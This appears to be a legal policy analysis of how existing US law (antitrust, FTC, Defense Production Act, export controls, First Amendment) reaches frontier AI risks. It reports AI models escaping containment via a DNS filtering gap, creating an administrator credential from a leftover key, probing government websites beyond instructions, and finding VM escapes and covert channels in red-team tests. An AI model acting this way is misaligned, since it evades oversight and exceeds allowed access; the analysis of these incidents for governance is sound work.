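- Competitors can jointly ask for regulation, because courts protect the right to petition the government. If Congress then required the same tests of everyone, the companies would be obeying a law and not a private deal.
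- They can share safety research and write technical standards. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, qualifying projects get a rule-of-reason assessment, and those that notify the government face only ordinary damages instead of triple. The Act offers little help with an agreement to stop each other's research.
- They can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on whether the agency would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would be reassuring, but it would not prevent customers from suing.
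- They can seek an approved voluntary agreement under the DPA, with its defence against antitrust claims.

Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much antitrust relief they needed. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations, while Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. Both are partly right, because companies can exchange information about a dangerous flaw without much legal risk, but a binding limit on training would be much riskier. An agency cannot protect the companies from private lawsuits by announcing a waiver. That protection would require an act of Congress or an existing exception such as the one in the Defense Production Act (DPA).

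Neither Congress nor the administration has shown much sympathy for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. When AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson has also accused AI firms of frightening the public into supporting rules that would keep out smaller rivals.

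Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that existing law could handle real safety cooperation but that agency guidance would help. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that the leading developers lacked the incentives to prevent serious risks and that regulating in advance was the best policy. This second argument is a good reason to refuse an exemption, but it conflicts with Trump's position that existing powers suffice, because it assumes new regulation.

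### Khan, Teachout and the administration

Khan has argued for years that existing law already applies to AI companies. As FTC chair in April 2023, she said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" (O'Brien, 2023). Her September 2026 post about dangerous and unvetted products, which cited the penny candy case, applied the same idea to frontier AI. Under civil law, her argument has a reasonable basis in section 5, which bans unfair methods of competition (the ground of the candy ruling) as well as unfair practices. Congress did not apply the three-part injury test to unfair methods of competition, so a case on that ground avoids some of the problems with "likely" harm. But in the 1980s, appeals courts rejected FTC cases that stretched the idea of unfair competition without clear evidence of collusion, coercion or similar conduct.

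In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking a special regulator, the removal of state laws and immunity from competition law while announcing that they are building "illegally dangerous products". She argues that ordinary liability already discourages companies from building dangerous products, because investors will not fund a product that could lead to ruinous lawsuits. She wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to share enforcement, so that companies cannot escape the law by capturing one federal agency.

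On 26 September, Teachout argued that investors would stay away from a company that disclosed a risk of destroying civilisation, and that the company, knowing this, would not build the product. Anthropic disclosed such a risk a month later and completed a record share sale, which weakens this part of her argument. Her broader point about liability may still be right, because a warning in a prospectus is not the same as an expected court judgment.

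Khan and Teachout agree with Trump that existing law gives the government power over AI companies, and Teachout shares the administration's suspicion of special treatment for the industry. But neither supports Trump's suggestion that no new law is needed. Within weeks of her post, Khan called on Congress to help regulate AI. Teachout wants safety laws and stronger whistleblower protection on top of existing liability.

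They also want much more enforcement than the administration has usually allowed. Trump's government told the FTC to reconsider old AI cases and has tried to override state AI laws, while Teachout considers state enforcement essential. The FTC has also proposed using its deception power against state regulation. In a draft policy statement, it warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, objecting in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth".

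The proposal probably would not stop a developer from making a model refuse to help build a weapon, since an open refusal does not mislead the user. But it would have the FTC oppose some state AI laws just as several states were using their own consumer laws against OpenAI. The FTC's October demands are closer to what Khan and Teachout want, and a strong case against either company would weaken the criticism that the administration claims powers it will not use.

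### Why case-by-case enforcement may come too late

Even a willing agency would have trouble using these laws as a safety system. An investigation takes months, and a contested case can take years. The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer and was still collecting documents in October, while developers kept training new models. People generally can't bring product liability claims until somebody has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit can still prevent harm, but it is weakest for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more in damages than it owns.

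Section 5 also doesn't specify how many tests a developer should run, how to isolate an agent or when a model is too dangerous to train. The FTC usually answers such questions one settlement at a time, and a settlement binds only the company that signed it. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required a "reasonable" security programme without telling the company what to do. An FTC order that simply required "reasonable" AI safeguards could fail for the same reason.

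The commission could write a general rule instead, and then fine companies for a first violation. But its procedure for consumer-protection rules is slow, and Congress has punished it for an ambitious proposal before. In 1978 the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children. The Washington Post mocked it as a "national nanny", and Congress then cut back its powers (Techdirt, *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, 2026). A rule on how to train frontier models would be further from the commission's usual work than a rule on food advertising.

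Teachout's best historical example is the car industry, where lawsuits exposed dangers and led to safety rules. The lawsuits helped show why the rules were needed, but it took a new statute, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, to let federal officials set standards that every new car had to meet before sale.

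## What limits would courts put on federal action?

Many of the statutes Trump could rely on contain broad words, such as "unfair", "facilities" and "appropriate", and an ambitious administration could try to use them to build a safety regime. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made that harder. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they want a clear sign from Congress before they let an old law support a major new programme. They are more lenient about national security, however. A company also has to go to court to benefit from any of these limits.

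### Judges read the statute for themselves

For forty years, *Chevron* deference required federal judges to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible, even if they would have read the law differently. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), relying on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which requires courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges can still consider an agency's view, but its weight depends on factors such as how thorough and consistent the agency has been.

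If Commerce had to defend its position that a foreigner's remote use of Fable 5 is an export, it would struggle to show consistency, having earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. But Anthropic might not get the full benefit of *Loper Bright*, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the part of the APA that the Court applied in that case. The meaning of "release" also depends partly on Commerce's own regulations. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts sometimes still defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation, though usually not if the reading is new and takes companies by surprise.

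The ruling matters more for the Defense Production Act (DPA), because Congress exempted DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking steps but not from its rules on court review. The DPA lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge can conclude that Congress used such words to give officials discretion. The judge then decides the limits of that discretion and whether officials reasoned sensibly within them. If Commerce brought back Biden's requirement that companies report large training runs, a quarterly report would probably survive this review.

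### Major powers need clear authorisation

A second doctrine applies when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had authority to set pollution limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 it decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas and renewables, which would cut coal's share from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The Court ruled that the EPA needed "clear congressional authorization" for such a plan and that the word "system" was too vague to provide it.

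Several features of the plan made the justices suspicious. The EPA had found a new kind of power in an old and rarely used provision, the plan would have restructured a whole industry, and managing the electricity grid was outside the agency's usual expertise. Congress had also repeatedly considered and rejected similar programmes.

If Commerce used the DPA's power to allocate "facilities" to require a federal permit for every training run above 10^26 operations, courts would probably strike down the permit system. No president has used the Act that way, and the permits would put one of the country's most valuable industries under federal control. Congress has also considered bills on testing frontier models without passing them. The government could fairly reply that Congress chose broad words in the DPA because it could not predict what national defence would need, but it has lost with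 similar arguments about other broad statutes, including one under which it tried to cancel $430 billion in student debt.

A DPA order that took over one data centre for three weeks would look much less like a major question. The doctrine therefore gives officials a reason to act against one company at a time rather than write a general rule, which would be more predictable and easier for the public to check. The doctrine also seriously weakens Trump's suggestion that new law is unnecessary, because the measures Amodei wants would have to cover every frontier developer.

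### What the tariff ruling decided

Trump lost a major Supreme Court case about his emergency powers seven months before his posts. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine justices held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs. Trump had argued that the Act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property let him tax imports from any country, at any rate and for any length of time. The majority held that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress uses words like "duty" when it wants to allow tariffs.

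In the ruling, Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that IEEPA lists nine verbs, including "prohibit", and described blocking or prohibiting foreign transactions as the kind of action Congress had in mind. If Trump ordered American developers to stop serving Russian companies, he would be using a power the Act names, though he would still have to deal with its exemption for informational materials. The ruling would be a much bigger problem for him if he charged developers a fee for each foreign customer, and the Constitution also forbids taxes on exports.

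The justices disagreed on whether the major-questions doctrine applies to emergency and foreign-affairs laws. Roberts applied it, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that the doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs. Roberts limited his answer to tariffs, a power that belongs to Congress in peacetime, and did not decide whether the doctrine applies to other foreign-affairs powers.

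A developer challenging an export order therefore cannot count on five votes for the doctrine. It should have a better chance against an order to stop training a model in Texas, because that order has only a weak connection to foreign affairs.

### Reasons, and how much officials can keep secret

Under the APA, a court can also set aside a decision within an agency's power if the agency has not explained it properly. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), officials had dropped a rule requiring cars to have either automatic seat belts or airbags because they doubted that the belts would work. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had not explained why they didn't simply require airbags.

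This duty applies to some security decisions too. In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon's reasons included Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G networks and an award its founder had received from the Chinese state. Two months later, a federal judge in Washington suspended the decision because the explanation and evidence were inadequate. The Pentagon then agreed to take Xiaomi off the list. An American developer could make the same argument if officials restricted it under a law covered by the APA and gave little reason beyond the power of its models.

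Officials can still keep a good deal secret. The APA exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from public notice and comment, and judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the company. But in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government must normally let a company see and answer the unclassified evidence before taking its property. President Barack Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon.

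*Ralls* rests on the Constitution, not the APA, so Anthropic could have cited it in June and asked for a written account of the jailbreak with the classified parts removed. But Ralls owned the wind farms in that case, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. A judge might therefore decide that Anthropic lost no property when Commerce stopped it from serving foreigners.

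### Are code and chatbot answers speech?

The First Amendment could limit federal power over AI even where a statute is clear. The best-known case about code is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code online, which the government treated as an export requiring a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning official control over speech before publication. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and were largely free from court review.

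Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had similar faults, but *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Model weights are a harder case than source code, because people can read source code to learn how a program works, but hardly anyone could learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A developer that publishes its weights for researchers to study has a better free-speech claim than one that keeps them secret and sells access. Even then, a court could follow *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which judges accepted that code is speech but let the government restrict a program because its function was to unlock copy-protected films. A restriction based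 on a model's ability to break into computers would probably get the same fairly lenient review.

Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that she declined to rule on whether the chatbot's output was speech. She did allow Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive that output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her approach. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has since raised the First Amendment in a widow's suit alleging that ChatGPT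 helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that without First Amendment protection, officials could dictate what a model may or must say. EFF, the digital rights group, gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees that a model's answers are protected speech. He argues that a model can produce almost any opinion, including many that neither its developer nor its user has held, so its answers are no more the developer's speech than a child's words are the parents'. But he thinks the First Amendment would still give some weaker protection, as it does when the government regulates listening or loudspeakers.

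Salib is persuasive about the developer, but the user's First Amendment claim does not depend on a human speaker. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, made this point at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), saying that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he has no First Amendment rights himself. This makes a ban on political answers very hard to defend.

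Courts might treat a ban on weapons instructions differently. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A court might accept a narrow order against a model that gives out comparably dangerous instructions, but the government would find it much harder to justify shutting down the whole model, because that would also block its lawful answers.

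AI agents are further from protected speech because they act as well as write. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the same panel what the First Amendment would have to do with an agent that buys the wrong airline ticket. The answer is probably very little. OpenAI's agents likewise did not gain a right to run commands on Hugging Face's servers just because a language model had written the commands.

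### When does a request become a threat?

Officials who lack the power to order something may ask for it instead, and the main limit on such requests is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the association sue. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes Justice Sotomayor's rule that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly". Officials may try to convince a company to suppress speech they dislike, but they may not coerce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the line between the two as fine.

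Informal pressure can work quickly. In 2025, after learning that Google's Gemma model had invented defamatory stories about her, Senator Marsha Blackburn told Google to "shut it down". Google disabled consumer access the next day, according to Mchangama's *Don't Jawbone AI Companies*. One senator cannot fine Google or refuse it a licence, so a court might see her demand as harsh persuasion rather than coercion. The administration's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 looks more coercive, because the government had forced Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier.

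OpenAI would still have trouble winning under *Vullo* because it would have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, when their apparent concern was hacking. A customer who sued instead would have to prove that the pressure caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users because they could not trace the removal of their posts to specific government pressure. OpenAI's customers would probably lose for the same reason if the company maintained that it had agreed freely.

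### The Cato Institute's case for limits on punishment

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that limiting the government's power to sanction frontier AI developers is as urgent as restraining the developers, because sanctions put protected expression at risk. Policymakers have moved quickly to restrain developers, he writes, while the power to sanction them "faces few clear limits". Cato had already joined a brief supporting Anthropic's suit over its supply-chain designation (Reason, 2026). Grossi (2026), in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, calls that designation "punishment for protected speech".

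One reply is that security threats move faster than legislation or lawsuits. If a new jailbreak lets criminals attack hospitals today, officials cannot spend three months collecting comments on a draft rule. Kavanaugh argued this more generally in the tariff case. He wrote that Congress usually wants the president to have "substantial authority and flexibility" to protect the country, and that judges should not read security statutes with a bias against the president.

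Roberts answered with Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Congress can end one over a president's objection only with enough votes to override a veto.

The need for speed is a good argument for letting officials act first, but not for excusing them from giving reasons or facing a judge later. A statute could let Commerce suspend a model immediately and then require written findings and a court hearing within two weeks. Londono's complaint about missing limits fits export control well, because Congress has removed most court review of it. The complaint fits the designation less well, since one judge overturned part of the designation after Hegseth skipped steps that Congress had required.

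### Why a legally weak order can still work

Trump's tariffs are the best example of an unlawful order getting results. The Supreme Court ruled against them about a year after he announced the first ones, and importers had to keep paying in the meantime. By the time of the ruling, according to the government's account in Kavanaugh's dissent, Trump had used the tariffs to get trade deals with China, Britain and Japan. An AI company would have even more reason to give in quickly, because a frontier model can become outdated within a few months.

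A company can ask for a preliminary injunction to avoid the wait, but it normally has to show that it will suffer irreparable harm without one. Elon Musk's xAI failed to show this when it challenged a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. On 31 July 2026, the day before the law took effect, a judge refused to block it, and he refused again on 4 September (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The second time, he found no immediate, irreparable harm and left the free-speech question open (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026).

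By then xAI had already changed its chatbot, Grok, in Minnesota. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the judge considered those changes. A company that complies with a law while challenging it may make its own harm look less urgent, but one that refuses risks penalties if it loses. Minnesota's was a state law, but the same problem can arise with a federal order.

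A company that later wins in court may not recover its losses. Importers can seek refunds of the tariffs they paid to the Treasury, but Anthropic paid the government nothing in June, and the APA does not allow damages for lost sales. Officials can also withdraw an order before a judge rules on it. In *West Virginia*, the justices ruled even though the government did not intend to enforce the old coal plan, because it had not promised never to bring the plan back. A company willing to continue litigating could use that precedent to keep its case alive after a withdrawal.

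Most frontier developers have good reasons to avoid suing the government. They need export licences, government customers and early warning of security threats, and a public dispute can frighten investors. The Commerce Department eased its June restrictions on Anthropic within two weeks, probably sooner than a contested lawsuit would have ended. Anthropic did sue over the supply-chain designation, but Trump's ban on its products had left it with much less government goodwill to protect.

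## Which frontier AI risks do these powers reach, and which do they miss?

Even a power that would survive in court cannot help if officials do not know about the danger or if it arises at a stage the power does not cover. Most of the powers described so far apply when a company exports, sells or advertises something, or after someone has suffered harm. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a developer is training a model or using it internally.

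### What lawyers had found by 2024

Two years before Trump's posts, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the federal government could track and license AI chips and the training of frontier models, and license the models' release, without new legislation. The paper, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, gave the short answer as "no".

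They then ranked the partial substitutes, with the Defense Production Act (DPA) and export controls at the top. Parts of the ranking are now out of date. The Commerce Department was already collecting reports on large training runs when they wrote, and Trump ended that six months later. They also expected free speech to be the main legal obstacle to export controls on models, but in June 2026 the harder question was whether remote use counts as an export.

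Bullock and colleagues also found several less obvious powers:

- **Contract conditions.** Under the Procurement Act of 1949, the president can set policies for federal purchasing. He could require contractors to have their frontier models tested before release, and perhaps forbid them to do business with developers that refuse.
- **Foreign investment review.** A committee led by the Treasury can review foreign stakes in companies that develop critical technology, and the president can block a deal on its advice.
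- **Injunctions against weapons work.** The Justice Department can ask a judge to stop someone from knowingly helping to develop a biological or chemical weapon, without prosecuting anyone.
- **Nuclear secrecy.** The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and a capable model might work out some of it from public sources.

The contract conditions could cover training and internal use, which export control mostly misses. Bullock and colleagues thought even the ban on dealing with other companies would probably hold up in court. That looks optimistic, since several appeals courts had already blocked Joe Biden's attempt to use the same Act to get contractors' workers vaccinated against COVID-19. A testing rule for AI that the government buys would be much closer to ordinary purchasing, but a developer could avoid the rule by giving up federal business.

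Klarman and Conner were more hopeful about existing statutes. *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (2024) argued that regulation should start with vigorous enforcement of those laws. Klarman's organisation, Governing for Impact, and Conner's, the Center for American Progress, had already surveyed them in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers fields such as finance, where agencies already supervise the businesses that use AI. This is compatible with the answer from Bullock and colleagues, because a bank regulator can examine a bank's lending software under its ordinary powers, but no agency has similar supervision over the company that trained the model.

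### Who could act, and when

The table lists five risks and the powers officials could plausibly use at each stage, assuming Congress keeps the DPA in force. The times are rough estimates based on comparable actions, such as the three days Commerce took to restrict Fable 5.

| Risk | During training | During internal deployment | At release | After harm | Evidence and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
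| AI-enabled cyberattack | Commerce could demand test results if Trump revived DPA reporting | Commerce, likewise; prosecutors if staff knowingly use the model to break in | Commerce by export letter; the NSA if the developer volunteers for review | Prosecutors against the attacker; the FTC, states and victims against the developer | A test or jailbreak report could support a letter within days; court cases need logs and take months or years |
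| Help with biological weapons | Commerce could demand test results under the DPA | The Justice Department by injunction, if someone knowingly helps a weapons plot | Commerce by export letter; possibly the Justice Department by injunction | Prosecutors against the weapon makers; states if a developer's gross carelessness kills | Expert tests of the model, or proof that someone knew of a plot; days to weeks |
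| Theft of weights | Prosecutors against thieves; Commerce over foreign staff; the Treasury's committee over foreign investors | The same officials, with the same powers | The same officials, while the weights stay secret | Prosecution or sanctions, but no way to recover every copy | Access logs and intelligence; days if the thief is in the US, perhaps never if abroad |
| An agent escaping its developer's control | Commerce could demand reports; a DPA order to stop the computers is untested | Commerce, likewise; California receives risk summaries | Commerce by export letter; the FTC by injunction if customers are likely to suffer | The FTC, states and victims; prosecutors only with proof of intent | The developer's monitoring logs; an escape can take minutes, an order days at best |
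| AI speeding up the making of its successors | Commerce could demand reports; no clear power to stop the work | Commerce, likewise; California receives risk summaries | Commerce could restrict foreign use of the product, but not the internal research | Depends on the harm | Records of how much research AI does; no tested procedure, so probably weeks or longer |

Existing law deals best with theft. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, whether or not the developer has released the model. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. The president can also block foreign investments that would give investors access to the technology. According to Bullock and colleagues, presidents blocked six deals between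 2012 and 2024 on the advice of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, all involving Chinese investors.

However, these laws target thieves and foreign buyers. No general federal statute sets how securely a frontier developer must protect its model weights, and US prosecutors have little power over a spy who has returned to China.

Biological weapons are a harder case. The power to seek an injunction looks promising because a judge could act before anyone made a weapon. The government might argue that a developer "knowingly" assists weapons work by releasing a model after its own tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Bullock and colleagues found no precedent for using the law against a general tool that a stranger might misuse, and they doubted that courts would treat releasing such a tool as knowing assistance.

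Screening DNA orders may be a better control than regulating the model. Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer usually still has to obtain DNA, and companies that make DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous organisms. Requiring these checks would also give some protection against models that people have downloaded or that come from abroad. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that the health department could already require them under a 2002 law on dangerous biological agents, but they thought courts would probably reject an attempt to license AI models under the same law.

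The powers in the table are weakest at the early stages, particularly for escape and for AI that builds its successors. A developer that uses a model only for its own research may not have exported anything, misled a customer or hurt anyone. Apart from the DPA, nearly all the powers that could stop its work apply only if it has done one of those things or wants something from the government.

Bullock and colleagues also considered section 606(c) of the Communications Act, which lets the president close certain electronic devices in a national emergency if they emit radio waves and are suitable as navigation aids from more than five miles away. A lawyer could argue that a data centre fits this description, but no president has used the power, and a judge would have good reason to be sceptical.

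The same model may also be riskier in internal use than in public use. The newsletter Transformer pointed out after the Hugging Face attack that AI companies run models without guardrails inside their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model that found a signing key left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Evidence of such an event is in the developer's own logs, so officials would normally learn of it only if the company told them or they already knew to ask.

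### The OpenAI pause of September 2026

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was training on search tasks. OpenAI had cut it off from the live internet and given it a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

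OpenAI later extended the stop to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company explained that its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It announced the wider pause on 25 September, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives 1 October as its end date.

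No law clearly required the company to tell a federal agency about the escape. Biden's reporting order would have required the company to give the Commerce Department its training plans and test results, but the rule drafted under it called for quarterly reports, so the department might not have learned of the escape until long after the restart. California's incident law probably did not apply either, since the model had hurt nobody.

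OpenAI did warn federal agencies about other incidents, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the evaluator Transluce separately found agents, apparently from OpenAI, trying to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department said it found no evidence of any impact. Officials relied at least partly on OpenAI and a private evaluator to learn what agents had done on government websites.

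If someone at OpenAI had called the federal government on the evening of the escape, the Justice Department would have had little to prosecute, because contacting a chatbot that is open to the public is not obviously hacking. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter requiring a licence before its foreign researchers worked on the model. That would have disrupted the team, but American researchers could have continued the training run. The FTC would have had to convince a judge that an internal training run was likely to injure consumers.

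A DPA order directing OpenAI to stop using its computers for this work comes closest to a legal basis for the pause. The government had never used the allocation power for such a purpose, and lawyers would probably have needed longer to write the order than OpenAI needed to fix the filter.

Blocking the restart would have been slightly easier, because officials would have had more than a week. California's attorney general might have asked a state judge for a temporary order, relying mainly on the July attack. He would have needed evidence that the new safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI had nearly all of it. The FTC sent its demand for documents on 14 October, two weeks after training resumed. OpenAI described the new safeguards on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

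According to that account, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment system. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate. An inspector without comparable models and computing power might have approved the system before anyone found those flaws.

The pause is good evidence that a developer can respond faster and more broadly than any agency. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop, what counted as a repair and when to start again, and no outsider had the authority to overrule it. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards.

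### Stopping the release of dangerous weights

Suppose an American company has trained a model that can turn newly announced software flaws into working attacks. On Monday, an official in Washington learns that the company plans to post the weights online that Friday, free for anyone to download.

The federal review of new models is no help, because it is voluntary and leaves out open-weight models. Commerce's best option is probably another "is informed" letter. The export rules exclude already published software, but these weights are still unpublished on Monday. Commerce could argue that posting them would export them to every country at once. The developer would answer that the exclusion exists so that people can publish software without asking permission. Even Biden's AI Diffusion Rule left out published weights.

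Commerce narrowed the exclusion in 2020, when it kept control over certain computer files for making guns with automated tools, even when someone posts them online. It could write a similar exception for model weights, and Congress has exempted it from the usual public comment period. But the gun rule covered items already on the control list. For model weights, Commerce would first have to define which ones are dangerous, and it would struggle to do that well within days.

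Commerce could also use 15 C.F.R. § 744.6, which restricts Americans' "support" for certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence. Bullock and colleagues describe an argument that giving people access to a model can count as support. Relying on that argument might avoid some of the free-speech problems of banning the publication of software. It would be fairly strong if the developer were helping a particular Chinese intelligence unit, but much weaker against a company that offers the same file to everyone and does not know who will download it.

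Officials could also turn to the FTC, on the theory that the company is giving criminals the means to injure consumers. They would need a judge to act within four days, based on a prediction about what other people will do. It might work better to call the developer and ask it to wait while software makers repair the most serious flaws, or to ask a website that hosts model weights not to carry these. If officials backed the request with threats, they could violate the First Amendment's limits on coercion.

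By Saturday the options are much worse. A hosting site can remove the file, but anyone who has copied it can post it elsewhere. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Prosecutors can pursue criminals who use the model, and the Treasury can sanction foreign groups, but both have to identify the attackers first.

The most useful response after release is probably defensive. Federal agencies could help hospitals and power companies find and fix their weak points, perhaps using the same model. Defenders also benefit from open weights, which is one reason not to treat every such release as a disaster. If a Chinese company had already published an equally capable model, blocking the American one would achieve little. Officials would have to test both models before Friday to find out whether they were equally capable.

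### Law, information, expertise and willingness

The powers fall short in the two cases for different reasons. In the open-weights case, the official knows about the danger four days ahead but has no reliable power to prevent the release. The escape at OpenAI was over before any agency could have acted, so a stronger legal power could have made a difference only with a duty to report quickly. Even with that duty, agencies would have lacked a clear power to stop training.

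Only Congress can fill most of the legal gaps, but Trump could get the government more information himself by signing an order like Biden's under the Defense Production Act and asking for incident reports as well as test results. Bullock and colleagues found the public legal arguments against Biden's order unconvincing, although they agreed that continuous reporting was unusual. Before that order, Commerce had last used this power to survey the AI industry in 1994.

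Section 703 of the DPA also lets agencies recruit experts outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. Section 710 allows a reserve of outside executives for emergencies, but it had no active units when Bullock and colleagues wrote. Neither section creates the facilities needed to test a model like OpenAI's Astra. When officials presented the voluntary framework in August, companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would examine their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

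The government's willingness to use these powers is the hardest to assess. Trump agreed in September to share information on AI dangers with China, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports. OpenAI had stopped its most advanced training that same week. The Trump administration had shown in June that it would act against a model it considered dangerous, so it is willing to use its powers in at least some cases. But Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. A developer therefore cannot easily predict whether the same conduct will bring a letter from the Commerce Department.

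### The case for flexible powers

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between preventive rules and later liability in 1984. Liability has the advantage when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, because the company can choose the cheapest effective precaution. Frontier AI companies fit this description well. OpenAI knew how its network filter worked, whereas a rule written a year earlier might have required a different safeguard that left the gap open.

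Legislators also have to define the danger in advance, and they can easily get it wrong. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains why that duty might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the Act's reference to harm to property seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines. Broad terms in US law, such as "unfair" practices, do not have this particular weakness.

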